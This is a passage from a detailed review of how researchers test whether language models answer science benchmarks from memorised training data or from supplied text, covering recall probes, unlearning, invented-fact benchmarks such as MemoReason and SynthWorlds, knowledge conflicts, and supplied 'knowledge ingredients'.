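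Studies differ in what they show the model and what they ask it to recall. *DMCD* (2026), which uses a model to infer cause and effect between variables, had the model complete a distinctive sentence from each source paper and found no sign that it could retrieve them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had models guess a missing answer option, on the premise that a model that memorised a question can rebuild parts of it that nobody could infer from the rest. But its researchers suspect that patterns in some of their questions help models guess the option, so a correct guess doesn't prove that the model memorised the question.

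Other benchmarks test memory by asking for the finding itself. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of astrophysics papers, also ran agents without tools for running code and required a guess on every task. The agents got fewer than 9 per cent right. The paper cautions that this figure is not a strict upper bound on contamination. For instance, an agent might remember a paper's method, which would help only when it can run code.

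*CGBench* (2025), a benchmark on clinical genetics papers, replaced each paper with its PubMed identification number. The models still did better than chance on the broader classifications, but needed the text for the most fine-grained ones. This test can miss what a model remembers, since the model could have learned a paper's contents well without linking them to an eight-digit number.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests whether models can produce a published formula from a description of its variables. In 9.3 per cent of the tasks, every model reproduced the formula, though some may have derived a simple formula from the variables instead of recalling it. Memory can also steer an answer. When the study added unpublished structure to the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all fourteen models recovered the published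 form and none found the full law.

### AgentIdeaBench as a worked case

In *AgentIdeaBench*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked models for a new, testable hypothesis in a narrow research field. In one setting the model received a set of reference papers, and in the other it searched the literature itself. Three critic models scored the hypotheses from 1 to 10 on qualities such as originality and feasibility. With reference papers supplied, scores rose by 0.54 points for each year that a model's cutoff was more recent. The researchers had assembled the references around recent papers, which newer models might have remembered, so they ran three checks for this.

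The first safeguard against memorization was to include only target papers published after the cutoffs of nearly all the models. The second was a regression of scores on the time between a model's cutoff and each paper's publication, which found almost no slope (+0.007 points per year with references, p = 0.75). This is weak evidence that the models did not remember the results. Nearly all the papers were published after the cutoffs, so the regression mostly compares papers a model could not have seen with each other.

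For the third check, they asked 21 models to recite each target paper's background and reference list. They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| Text to recite | Average overlap | Reported as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.014 | 91% |
| Reference list | 0.060 | 79% |

An overlap of 0.014 is lower than two unrelated English paragraphs usually get from shared words such as "the" and "of", probably because most models declined to answer. If a refusal scores about zero, the other 9 per cent of answers must have averaged about 0.16 (0.014/0.09), which two independent paragraphs on the same topic could reach. The 0.014 therefore mostly reflects the 91 per cent refusal rate and adds little evidence beyond it.

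Whether a model says it knows a paper is weak evidence of whether it does. A model may deny knowing a paper because developers train models to decline when unsure, or because it knows the result but doesn't connect it to the paper's title. Models also claim to know papers they don't. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to recall social science papers whose effect sizes it could not give correctly.

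The request also left out the paper's result, which matters most. A model that knew velmurin has a half-life of 12 days would have an advantage in predicting that result, even if it could not recite any of the introduction or name a single reference.

Mo and colleagues correlated how much of the earlier literature each model could reproduce with its score when it had the reference papers. The correlation was −0.32, and they concluded that memorisation gives no measurable advantage. They report no p-value, but a standard test for 21 models gives about 0.16. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.66 to 0.13, so the true value could be zero or slightly positive.

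Even a strongly negative correlation would not support the conclusion. Older models tend to score lower, and the oldest tested, Mistral-7B, made up reference lists where others declined, reaching an overlap of 0.17. "Recall" may therefore partly measure a weak model's tendency to make up references. Comparing each model's scores on papers it can and cannot recite would remove the differences in ability between models. The scoring also penalises memory to some extent, because the critics search for earlier work and mark down ideas already in it. On a benchmark that rewards matching the hidden paper, recall could raise scores instead.

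The models probably did not memorise the target papers, but the evidence for this is mainly the publication dates. This doesn't show that the scores reflect use of the supplied papers. In a separate control, models given only the name of the field did as well as models given the reference papers (a difference of 0.09 points, p = 0.11), so what they had learned about the field in training was enough.

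### What a positive or negative result is worth

The value of a memory check depends on *a*, the share of remembered papers that it flags, and *b*, the share of other papers that it flags by mistake. A positive result multiplies the odds that the model remembers the paper by *a*/*b*, and a negative result multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*).

Suppose a recitation test flags 10 per cent of remembered papers and 1 per cent of others, and that the model has a 50 per cent chance of remembering a given paper. A positive result raises that probability to 91 per cent, but a negative one lowers it only to 48 per cent, so the test is good for confirming memory but nearly useless for ruling it out. Low detection rates are plausible, since Calderon and colleagues found that even strong models fail to recall many facts that they can supply in the original context.

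If the model reproduces a hidden detail it could hardly have guessed, such as distinctive wording or an unusual number, that justifies removing the question or reporting its score separately. The match does not prove that the model used this memory when it answered the benchmark question, or that it remembers the other papers in the set. The model may also have learned the detail from a review that quoted the paper.

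A negative result means that the model did not reveal the paper under one particular prompt. How strongly it supports the claim that the model has no memory of the paper depends on *a*, which a tester can estimate by running the same check on papers that the model has certainly trained on. In AgentIdeaBench, Mo and colleagues tested only the target papers, so their result gives no estimate of *a*. BrainBench included papers known to be in the training data, and the check failed to identify them.

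### Suppressing the memory

Another approach is to suppress the model's knowledge and test whether it can work out the answer again. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 textbook computer science algorithms, not the findings of recent papers. They used a process called unlearning, which trained three small open models to answer questions about an algorithm without revealing how it works. They then set programming tasks that needed the algorithm, and let each model run code and revise its attempts.

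Before unlearning, the two models that reason at length could solve nearly all the tasks. Afterwards, the three models between them recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms without hints, mostly simple ones. With step-by-step hints, the two reasoning models recovered every algorithm at least once, which suggests that unlearning had not destroyed their ability to program.

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on how often a model could invent the algorithm, because some of the knowledge may survive unlearning. But the rate could also be too low if unlearning made a model avoid ideas close to the forbidden ones. In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged and stopped the models from writing words connected with an algorithm's name. Recovery rates fell by 19 to 39 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the models depend heavily on memorised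 knowledge, but the ban may also have disrupted the models' reasoning by removing words they needed to plan a solution.

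## Replacing the facts in the text

Unlearning changes the model, but experimenters can instead change the text so that what the model has memorized no longer gives the right answer. Suppose a model learned in training that velmurin has a half-life of 12 days. An experimenter could rename the compound "toraquil" throughout the paper. This creates an invented fact, because the model learned nothing about toraquil in training and has to take its half-life from the text. Or they could keep the name velmurin and change the half-life to 8 days. The text then contradicts what the model learned, which is called a knowledge conflict.

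In a knowledge conflict, a wrong answer can show its source. A model that reads "8 days" and answers "12 days" has almost certainly used its memory. But it may have read the text correctly and decided that 8 was a mistake, so the test measures which source the model prefers as well as whether it can read.

Wrong answers about toraquil are less informative, because a model can misread a text for many reasons. Experimenters therefore ask the same questions about the original and the invented text. The score on the original minus the score on the invented text is the familiarity gap. Changing only the name is risky, because a model might recognise the paper from its dose, soil and temperature and recall the half-life of 12 days. Changing the half-life as well makes the remembered answer wrong.

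### How research on knowledge conflicts began

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) formalised the problem in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, using general questions and news rather than academic papers. They chose questions whose answer was a name, a date or a number, and replaced the answer wherever it appeared in the passage. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

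They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They then counted how often it gave the original answer (*p*_o) or the substitute (*p*_s) after the change, and computed the memorisation ratio:

*M* = *p*_o / (*p*_o + *p*_s)

The ratio leaves out all other answers. If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 30 times and something else 50 times, the ratio is 0.4, although half the answers came from neither source. Such answers made up at least 15 per cent of the total even when the researchers replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". That edit creates no conflict, so some of the errors came from the editing.

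On questions like those in its training set, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent for one with 11 billion. Models trained with less relevant passages also relied more on memory. When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. A model with a high ratio may therefore be able to read its passages but have learned not to rely on them.

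The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) notes that later studies disagreed about whether models follow the supplied passage or their memory. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) describes two of these studies. One found that models rely almost entirely on the passages when a good search system supplies them. The other argued that models reject passages with a swapped name because the result is incoherent, since a passage about "Taiwan" in 1917 still describes Germany in every other respect. It instead tested coherent false passages written by a model. Models accepted these when they had no other evidence, but answered from memory when they also saw a passage that supported the remembered answer.

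The task may also matter. *Task Matters* (2025) keeps the facts constant and varies the task, because correcting grammar needs little knowledge while checking a claim may need both memory and the text. It warns that conflicts between the two can be especially harmful when a model grades other models, as in many current benchmarks.

### Contradictory medical evidence

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, altered real research reports. They started with 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, each with the abstracts or full texts of the relevant clinical trials. The questions ask whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. GPT-5-mini replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. It left everything else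 unchanged.

Without the trial reports, the nine models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the altered treatments than about the real ones. With the reports, they gave largely the same answers for both, whether the treatment had been replaced with a made-up word or a poison. When the models were prompted to be sceptical, altering the treatment raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

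The models clearly accepted the altered reports, but they may not have worked out their answers from them. The experiment changes only the treatment's name, so the correct answer stays the same. A model that recognised the trial from its other details and remembered the review's conclusion would also be marked correct. To separate reading from memory, the researchers would have needed to change the results too, for instance by swapping the two groups so that "higher" became "lower".

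*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) uses unaltered documents. Each of its 920 items pairs a yes/no health question, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, with two documents that support opposite answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the eight models.

| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Both, correct one first | Both, incorrect one first |
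|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The correct answer is "no" for 73.5 per cent of the items, so a score near 80 without documents is weak evidence of medical knowledge. The scores with the incorrect document are even harder to interpret, because the prompt told the models to answer from the document, and a model that followed the prompt would score zero. GPT-4o seems to have followed the incorrect document only about a third of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini more than half. Someone testing safety would prefer GPT-4o, but someone testing whether a model uses the supplied text would prefer GPT-4.1 mini.

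Document order also affects scores. GPT-4o scored 13 points higher when the correct document came first, so a test with two conflicting texts should present them in both orders.

### MemoReason: the same article with invented facts

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the facts in a text with invented ones and keeps the task the same. It has 1,200 questions, 12 on each of the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles about famous subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. Some can be answered by copying from the text, and others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another kind of inference. When the facts change, the correct answer may change, stay the same, or be missing from the text, in which case the model should reply that it cannot be determined.

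Next they turned each article into a template by marking every name, number and date that could be replaced. Rules kept the new text consistent:

- If an article reports 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers must also add up.
- Dates and quantities keep their order, so nobody takes office before being born.
- New values come from a limited range around the old ones, which prevents lifespans of 800 years.
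- Linked words change together, such as the name of a country and the word for its people.
- Descriptions that point to one real person, such as "the greatest sprinter", become vaguer.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed human changes, and the work took about 200 hours. The team searched Wikipedia and the web to check that none of the new names existed, and a solver chose numbers that satisfied the rules. Each template produced ten invented versions, for a total of 12,000 questions.

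For each question *i*, the paired difference is

Δ*ᵢ* = (average score on the ten invented versions) − (score on the real version)

If a model answers the real version correctly and 7 of the 10 invented ones, Δ*ᵢ* is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. Averaging Δ*ᵢ* over the questions gives the change in accuracy, which is the familiarity gap with the sign reversed. Some earlier comparisons set invented questions against a different set of real ones, which may have been easier. This design avoids that problem by comparing versions of the same question.

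The table shows the changes in percentage points. For reasoning questions that models got wrong on the invented text, the last column gives the share of answers that matched the real-world fact.

| Model | Reasoning, answer changes | Copying, answer changes | Reasoning, answer stays the same | Errors matching the real fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1 | −9.3 | −3.2 | 1.0 |
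| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 | −7.0 | −3.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0 | −7.8 | +0.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | −6.5 | −4.2 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.6 | −5.0 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.6 | −1.9 | +1.5 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −3.1 | −1.7 | 2.0 |

On reasoning questions whose answer changes, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and every loss was statistically significant. The losses were usually largest on questions that needed inference other than arithmetic or dates.

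Reasoning cannot fully explain the drop, because scores also fell on questions that a model can answer by copying, and significantly for six models. Unfamiliar names may be harder to track and reproduce. Some of the loss could also come from faults in the invented texts. A replacement that made a question ambiguous or its answer key wrong would lower the score only on the invented version, and mostly on questions whose answer changes, which is where the losses are. Giving both versions to human readers would show how much of the loss comes from such faults.

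### What the wrong answers show

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether models skip the reasoning and recite a stored answer. If models did this, their wrong answers on the invented text should often match the real-world fact. Only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the failures on reasoning questions matched it. The researchers conclude that familiarity affects reasoning in some way other than copying a remembered answer.

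That conclusion fits the wrong answers, but the measure leaves out the correct ones. Suppose a model answers correctly about the real velmurin paper because it remembers the half-life of 12 days. In the altered version, about toraquil with a half-life of 8 days, it misreads a table and answers 15. Memory produced the whole difference between the two versions, but the measure records no copying because 15 does not match the real fact. A low rate shows that models seldom answer with a remembered fact that contradicts the text, but not how often memory helped them when the two agreed.

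Replacing the names also removes a cue that might prompt a model to recall the real fact. Tighidet and colleagues therefore tested four models on texts that kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates. The rate of outdated answers stayed low, at 2.0 to 3.2 per cent, so familiar names do not often lead these models to answer from memory.

They also tested whether the loss is larger for articles with names that appear more often in the training data, using OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data is public. The correlation was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03), so the loss did not clearly grow with frequency. All the articles were on famous subjects, so the test provides little evidence about obscure ones, which most papers are about.

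### Mixing real and invented facts

The researchers also replaced only some of the names and values in each article. A text with a real astronaut and an invented launch date contradicts what the model learned, so the model faces knowledge conflicts as well as unfamiliar names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67 per cent on the real texts, 91.88 when 80 per cent of the items were invented, and 92.30 when all were. Six of the seven models tested on the full series scored lowest when between 50 and 80 per cent of the items were invented, and 0.4 to 0.9 points higher when all were.

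These recoveries are small and could be noise. But if a text that conflicts with a model's parametric knowledge is harder than a completely invented one, a benchmark builder who leaves a few real names in the text will get a lower score and may wrongly attribute the drop to poor reasoning.

### The error ratio

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.37 points across all 1,200 questions, which looks minor. The error ratio makes the loss easier to see for a model with a high score. It divides the error rate on the invented texts by the error rate on the real ones:

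(100 − 92.30) / (100 − 95.67) = 7.70 / 4.33 = 1.78

Claude made 1.78 times as many errors once the facts were unfamiliar. Llama-3.1-8B made 1.06 times as many, with accuracy falling from 78.25 to 76.88 per cent. It already made many errors on the original facts, so the smaller increase does not mean it is better at reading new material.

The ratio becomes unstable as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Claude got 52 of the 1,200 real questions wrong, an error rate of 4.33 per cent. If ten of those errors came from faulty answer keys that the invented versions did not share, its ratio would be about 2.2. The gap and the ratio also rank models differently. OLMo-3-7B-Think has the largest gap, 5.31 points, but a ratio of only 1.28. Readers need both accuracies as well as the gap or the ratio.

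### SynthWorlds: two parallel encyclopedias

SynthWorlds, which Gu and colleagues built from Wikidata, also compares real and invented names, but its texts are new. It starts from a network of 161,000 facts, each linking two things, such as a person and a birthplace. A model renames every person, place and organisation. Each new name must suit the type of thing, so a river still sounds like a river. Related names must change together, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Every date moves by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them.

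A model then writes an article about each invented entity, using only the renamed facts. It cannot add facts about Vienna from its training data to an article on Austria, because nothing in its input identifies the subject as Austria. Afterwards, a model restores the real names, which gives two encyclopedias of over 6,000 articles with nearly the same sentences. Finally, the researchers tell a model that each invented article describes something real, ask it to identify the subject, and remove every article it identifies.

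Other quantities, such as heights and populations, are a problem for this method. A height of 8,848 metres identifies a mountain as Everest even if its name is changed, but a different height may conflict with general knowledge, so the researchers left such measurements unchanged.

They then wrote 1,200 questions in both sets of names, each requiring facts from two or more articles. One question with real names asks where the chairperson of Princess Sirindhorn's family lives. A solver has to find her family, then its chairperson, then that person's home.

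The models answered these questions in four settings. In the first, they had no articles. In one-step retrieval, a search system fetched articles once. In interleaved retrieval, the models could alternate between reasoning and searching. In the last setting, they received all the articles they needed plus some irrelevant ones. Scores are F1, which measures word overlap.

| Setting | GPT-5-mini, real names | GPT-5-mini, invented names | Gap, GPT-5-mini | Gap, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gap, GPT-OSS-20B | Gap, GPT-OSS-120B |
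|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No articles | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 19.8 |
| One-step retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Interleaved retrieval | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| All needed articles | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −10.3 | −9.2 |

Without articles, the models scored around 20 on the real questions and close to zero on the invented ones, so the renaming did stop them from answering from memory. One-step retrieval raised both scores but widened the gap in all four models. A single search may return the article on the princess but not the one on the chairperson, whose name does not appear in the question. A model may be able to recall the missing step if the royal family is real, but not if it is invented. Interleaved retrieval narrowed the gap, probably because the model could read the chairperson's name in one article and then search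 for it.

The search system also did worse with invented names. With one-step retrieval for GPT-5-mini, its first five results included 56.1 per cent of the needed articles when the names were real and 45.0 per cent when they were invented. The system uses a language model to index the articles, so part of the gap comes from that model and not from the one answering the questions.

The gap between scores on real and invented names can narrow because a model does worse on the real ones. With interleaved instead of one-step retrieval, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 41.0 to 30.7 on real names and from 20.2 to 18.4 on invented ones. Gu and colleagues report that the GPT-OSS models had trouble with the format of interleaved prompts.

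When models were given all the needed articles, they did no worse with invented names. The difference for GPT-5-mini is small enough to be chance, but the other models did clearly better on the invented articles. Gu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the real world distracts models from the text.

In a second task, models had to travel from one article to another by clicking links. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links, it reached its target in 50.8 per cent of the real cases and 19.8 per cent of the invented ones. When it could also read the articles, the gap between real and invented cases fell from 31.0 to 21.7 percentage points. Knowing that Ghent is in Belgium helps a reader guess which link leads towards Brussels, even if no article on the way mentions that fact. So supplying text removes the advantage of memory only if the text contains everything the task needs.

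### Why the two benchmarks disagree about supplied text

Both benchmarks can give models all the text they need, but inventing the facts had opposite effects on scores. GPT-OSS-120B lost 8.0 points on MemoReason's changed reasoning questions and gained 9.2 on SynthWorlds, while GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 and gained 10.3. Since the models are the same, the cause must lie in the tests. Several differences between the tests are plausible explanations, but the published results do not show which matter most.

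MemoReason changes the numbers, so a model has to do a new calculation, possibly with less convenient figures. SynthWorlds shifts all dates by the same amount, and its questions ask for a name or a date. In a separate test on 400 MemoReason questions whose answers stay the same, changing only the values lowered Qwen3.5-35B's score by 4.5 points but had no clear effect on the two OLMo models. The changed numbers may therefore explain part of the loss for some models, but they cannot explain why the models also did worse at copying names.

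The real articles also come from different sources. MemoReason takes them from Wikipedia, and a tested model has probably read them many times in nearly the same words. SynthWorlds' real articles are new texts that a model wrote about invented entities and that were then converted to refer to real ones. The real version therefore benefits from familiar wording in MemoReason but not in SynthWorlds, where it may also contain errors from the conversion. One published question about real people asks when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the conversion missed.

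The scoring also differs, because MemoReason uses a model to accept equivalent answers and SynthWorlds counts matching words. Real people often have several names, while an invented person usually has only the name in the text. A model that answers "Rama X" instead of "Vajiralongkorn" correctly identifies the Thai king but gets no credit because no words match. This could lower SynthWorlds scores on the real texts even if the model understands both versions equally well.

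Some invented names are easier for a model to handle than others. MemoReason uses names such as "Tarvien Molquesp" and "Velanthor", which a model has to process in unfamiliar pieces. SynthWorlds uses some names like these, but also "Caleb Ardent" and "Metrovale", which resemble ordinary English names. Replacing real names with ordinary but little-known ones would separate the effect of losing knowledge from the effect of strange spelling.

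One way to find the cause would be to apply each benchmark's replacement method to the other's articles and score both with the same judge. Until someone does this, a familiarity gap of a few points on supplied text is weak evidence that models rely on memory. The near-zero scores without articles are much stronger evidence that the method removes recall. Both studies use encyclopedia material, and facts are harder to replace in the text of a paper.

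### Editing a scientific paper

Studies that alter papers mostly do so to test automatic reviewers, so their edits are meant to introduce errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) has a model change equations, definitions, theorems or claims in real papers. A second check discards edits that look like typing errors because nothing later in the paper uses the value, and edits that leave the argument valid, such as a new parameter that is still within its permitted range. Testing whether a model reads a paper requires the opposite filter, which keeps edits that leave the paper sound.

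Some edits from this research would still be useful. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) changes the results that astronomy papers cite from other work, for example from 14.3 to 16.5 per cent. The new value is within about one standard error of the old one, so it is plausible, but it is different enough to show whether a model answered from the text or from memory. Other edits reverse the direction of a cited result or drop a qualifying word.

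The main difficulty is that numbers are repeated and interpreted elsewhere in a paper. In an example from *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026), changing a dataset's size from 215 documents to 80 makes phrases such as "medium-scale" and "a few hundred items" wrong, even though they do not contain the number. A model found claims that depend on a number in this way in 37.2 per cent of a sample of 199 recent papers on language benchmarks and datasets. When Kruthof had five language models edit artificial papers, the best corrected about 70 per cent of the sentences that described the changed number only indirectly.

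A builder who relies on a model to make the changes may therefore leave traces of the original result. In the velmurin paper, changing the half-life to 8 days but leaving "about a quarter remained after 24 days" would make the text support two answers. A model could then work out the original 12 days from the leftover sentence, and the tester would mistake this for memory.

The table shows what a builder could change in the velmurin paper. For the row on direction, I assume that the researchers also tested colder soil and found slower breakdown there.

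| Part of the paper | Possible change | What has to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Velmurin becomes toraquil | Abbreviations, product names, references and the chemical structure |
| Size of an effect | The half-life becomes 8 days | Measured amounts, charts, error margins, and words such as "slowly" |
| Direction of a finding | Breakdown is faster in cold soil | The abstract, the discussion, and any explanation by microbes that thrive in warmth |
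| Definition | "Half-life" means the time until a third remains | Every calculation, and the meaning of every cited half-life |
| Law | Each half-life removes the same number of milligrams | The data, the formula, and what readers know about decay |

Names are the easiest to replace, though a famous compound may still be recognisable from its structure or history. Effect sizes need more care, because the other statistics have to agree with them. Suppose a trial with 50 patients in each group reports average scores of 52 and 47, with a standard deviation of 10. The difference is half a standard deviation, so the *t* statistic is 0.5 × √(50/2) = 2.5, and the probability of a difference at least this large by chance is about 0.014. If the builder changes 47 to 50, the difference is 0.2 standard deviations, *t* is 1.0 and the probability is about 0.32. The effect is no longer significant, and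 the results no longer support a conclusion that recommends the treatment.

Reversing a finding affects the argument as well as the numbers, and people do not always agree on whether such an edit has worked. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) altered the logic of papers so that their claims no longer followed. Annotators judged 88 per cent of these changes correct, but they disagreed on 40 per cent of the edits to conclusions and 33 per cent of those to findings. Some of the disagreement came from adding the word "significant", which could be a statistical claim or emphasis. A test that depends on one such word needs several human checks before it is used to score a model.

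Laws and definitions are different because the rest of the paper depends on them. If each half-life removed the same number of milligrams, the velmurin would be gone after two half-lives, and the paper's measurements would make no sense. A careful writer could rebuild the whole paper around the new law, but a model that kept applying ordinary decay would then be using general knowledge, so its error would not show whether it remembered this paper.

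Mathematics papers are the hardest to change. A theorem's conclusion follows from its conditions, so changing one without the other usually makes the theorem false. Gu and colleagues suggest changing the notation instead, for example writing φ(α) for *f*(*x*). That may disguise a paper whose wording a model has memorised, but it is unlikely to disguise a well-known theorem, because a model can recognise it from its structure.

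## Supplying the facts a question needs

Altered texts keep a model from relying on what it has memorised. An experimenter can instead give every model the facts a question needs. If a model scores higher with those facts, it had either lacked them or failed to retrieve them. If it still answers wrongly, the likely cause is its reasoning.

The model in the earlier example recalls the half-life in 60 per cent of questions like the derivation item and, given the half-life, finishes the calculation in 70 per cent. It scores 42 per cent. Stating the half-life in every question would raise its score to 70 per cent. The 28-point gain comes from questions on which the model lacks only the half-life. On another 12 per cent of questions, it lacks the half-life and would also get the calculation wrong, so supplying the fact does not help. Missing knowledge contributes to 40 of the 58 points of error,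 but supplying it removes only 28.

### Knowledge ingredients

Li and colleagues built a test on this idea, called KRUX, for the study of scientific problem-solving that they presented at ICML in 2026. It has four steps:

1. A strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, answers the question and writes out its working.
2. An extractor, also DeepSeek-R1, lists every fact, definition or mechanism in the working as a general sentence, leaving out details specific to the question.
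3. The researchers check these sentences, which they call knowledge ingredients, for leaked answers.
4. They put the ingredients before the question and test a weaker model on it, averaging over five random orders of the ingredients.

One example from Li and colleagues asks why an AC motor on a variable-frequency supply also needs a variable voltage. The correct option is that varying the voltage avoids saturation. One ingredient is that the motor's speed depends on the supply frequency divided by the number of magnetic poles, and another is that induction motors need a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. Neither mentions saturation, so the model still has to connect the ratio to the correct option.

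The main results come from GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology with four options each. The questions do not come from papers. Li and colleagues tested two small open models. To improve the models' reasoning, they also trained three versions of each on worked solutions to maths problems, science problems or both.

| Accuracy on GPQA (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
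|---|---|---|
| Base model, no ingredients | 35.27 | 28.13 |
| Base model, ingredients from its own solutions | 34.24 | 29.06 |
| Base model, ingredients from DeepSeek-R1 | 47.19 | 43.57 |
| Best reasoning-trained version, no ingredients | 41.63 | 39.43 |
| Best reasoning-trained version, ingredients from DeepSeek-R1 | 54.46 | 54.73 |

With DeepSeek-R1's ingredients, each base model beat all its reasoning-trained versions that had no ingredients. The paper reports relative gains of at least 20 per cent over the base models and at least 10 per cent over the reasoning-trained ones. Qwen's score, for example, rose from 35.27 to 47.19, a gain of 34 per cent, or 11.9 percentage points. That was 13 per cent, or 5.6 points, above its best reasoning-trained version.

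The gains from ingredients and reasoning training were roughly additive. For the Qwen version trained on both kinds of problem, training alone added 5.5 points, ingredients alone added 11.9, and both together added 19.2. The paper describes reasoning-trained models as consistently ahead when all models get the same ingredients, but there is one exception. On LabBench, a set of biology laboratory questions, the maths-trained Qwen scored 41.17, slightly below the base model's 41.40.

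### What the remaining errors measure

Without ingredients, Qwen got 64.7 per cent of the GPQA questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1's ingredients cut this by 11.9 percentage points, which is about 18 per cent of the errors. They removed 21 per cent of Llama's errors. Correcting for guessing would not change these shares, because it increases the error rate and the reduction by the same factor.

Poor reasoning is not the only possible explanation for the other 82 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 averages 64 per cent across the ten benchmarks that Li and colleagues combined, and its wrong solutions can yield ingredients that are false or irrelevant. Even a correct solution may omit facts that a much smaller model lacks. The smaller model may also misread or ignore an ingredient. The 11.9 points are a net figure, and the ingredients may have led Qwen to change some right answers to wrong ones.

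Errors in a benchmark's tests can also be mistaken for failures of reasoning. *SciCode* (2024) contains research problems from mathematics and the natural sciences that models solve by writing code in several steps. Every model improved when given background text written by scientists but still did poorly, and *SciCode* took this as a sign that the problems were hard even as tests of coding alone. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the tests to reject correct solutions. With the background supplied, GPT-5.5 solved 55.7 per cent of the steps on the original benchmark and 95.1 per cent on the corrected one, so most of its errors on the original were not failures of reasoning.

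### Lacking a fact and failing to retrieve it

A gain from ingredients could mean that the model lacked the facts or that it knew them but failed to recall them. A model that never learned velmurin's half-life needs the paper or more training data, while one that stored the figure but does not produce it may only need a better prompt.

Calderon and colleagues made this distinction with their two tests of Wikipedia facts. They count a stored fact as recalled only if the model usually answers each of four questions about it, two of which run in the reverse direction. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model. As the models grew, more of their errors were failures of recall. For GPT-5.2, facts it had stored but could not recall made up more than 70 per cent of the errors, even when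 it could reason first.

Obscure facts are harder for models to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited. Without intermediate steps, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3 per cent of those from the least visited. If findings in little-read papers behave like facts from little-read pages, a strong model will often have stored a finding that it does not mention. A model as small as Qwen2.5-7B probably lacks many facts altogether, so its gain from ingredients is likely to come from both missing facts and failed recall.

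A model can also recall a fact but be marked wrong because of the form of its answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 general trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3 per cent of them, the fault was the format or length of the answer. With four examples in the prompt, the model answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly again. These faults matter less for multiple-choice questions such as GPQA's.

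Li and colleagues used the maths-trained models to try to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it knows but fails to retrieve. The maths-trained Qwen scored 39.47 per cent on GPQA, 4.2 points more than the base model, although its extra training contained no science. It might have learned useful facts from the maths problems, or become better at recalling what the base model already knew.

The researchers extracted the pieces of knowledge used in the maths-trained models' solutions. A model turned each piece into a multiple-choice recall question, such as what causes hyperfine structure in a type of spectroscopy, with four to six wrong answers. The researchers then tested the base and maths-trained models on these questions.

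| Accuracy on recall questions (%) | Qwen, base | Qwen, maths-trained | Llama, base | Llama, maths-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients from GPQA solutions | 72.30 | 73.02 | 70.94 | 68.94 |
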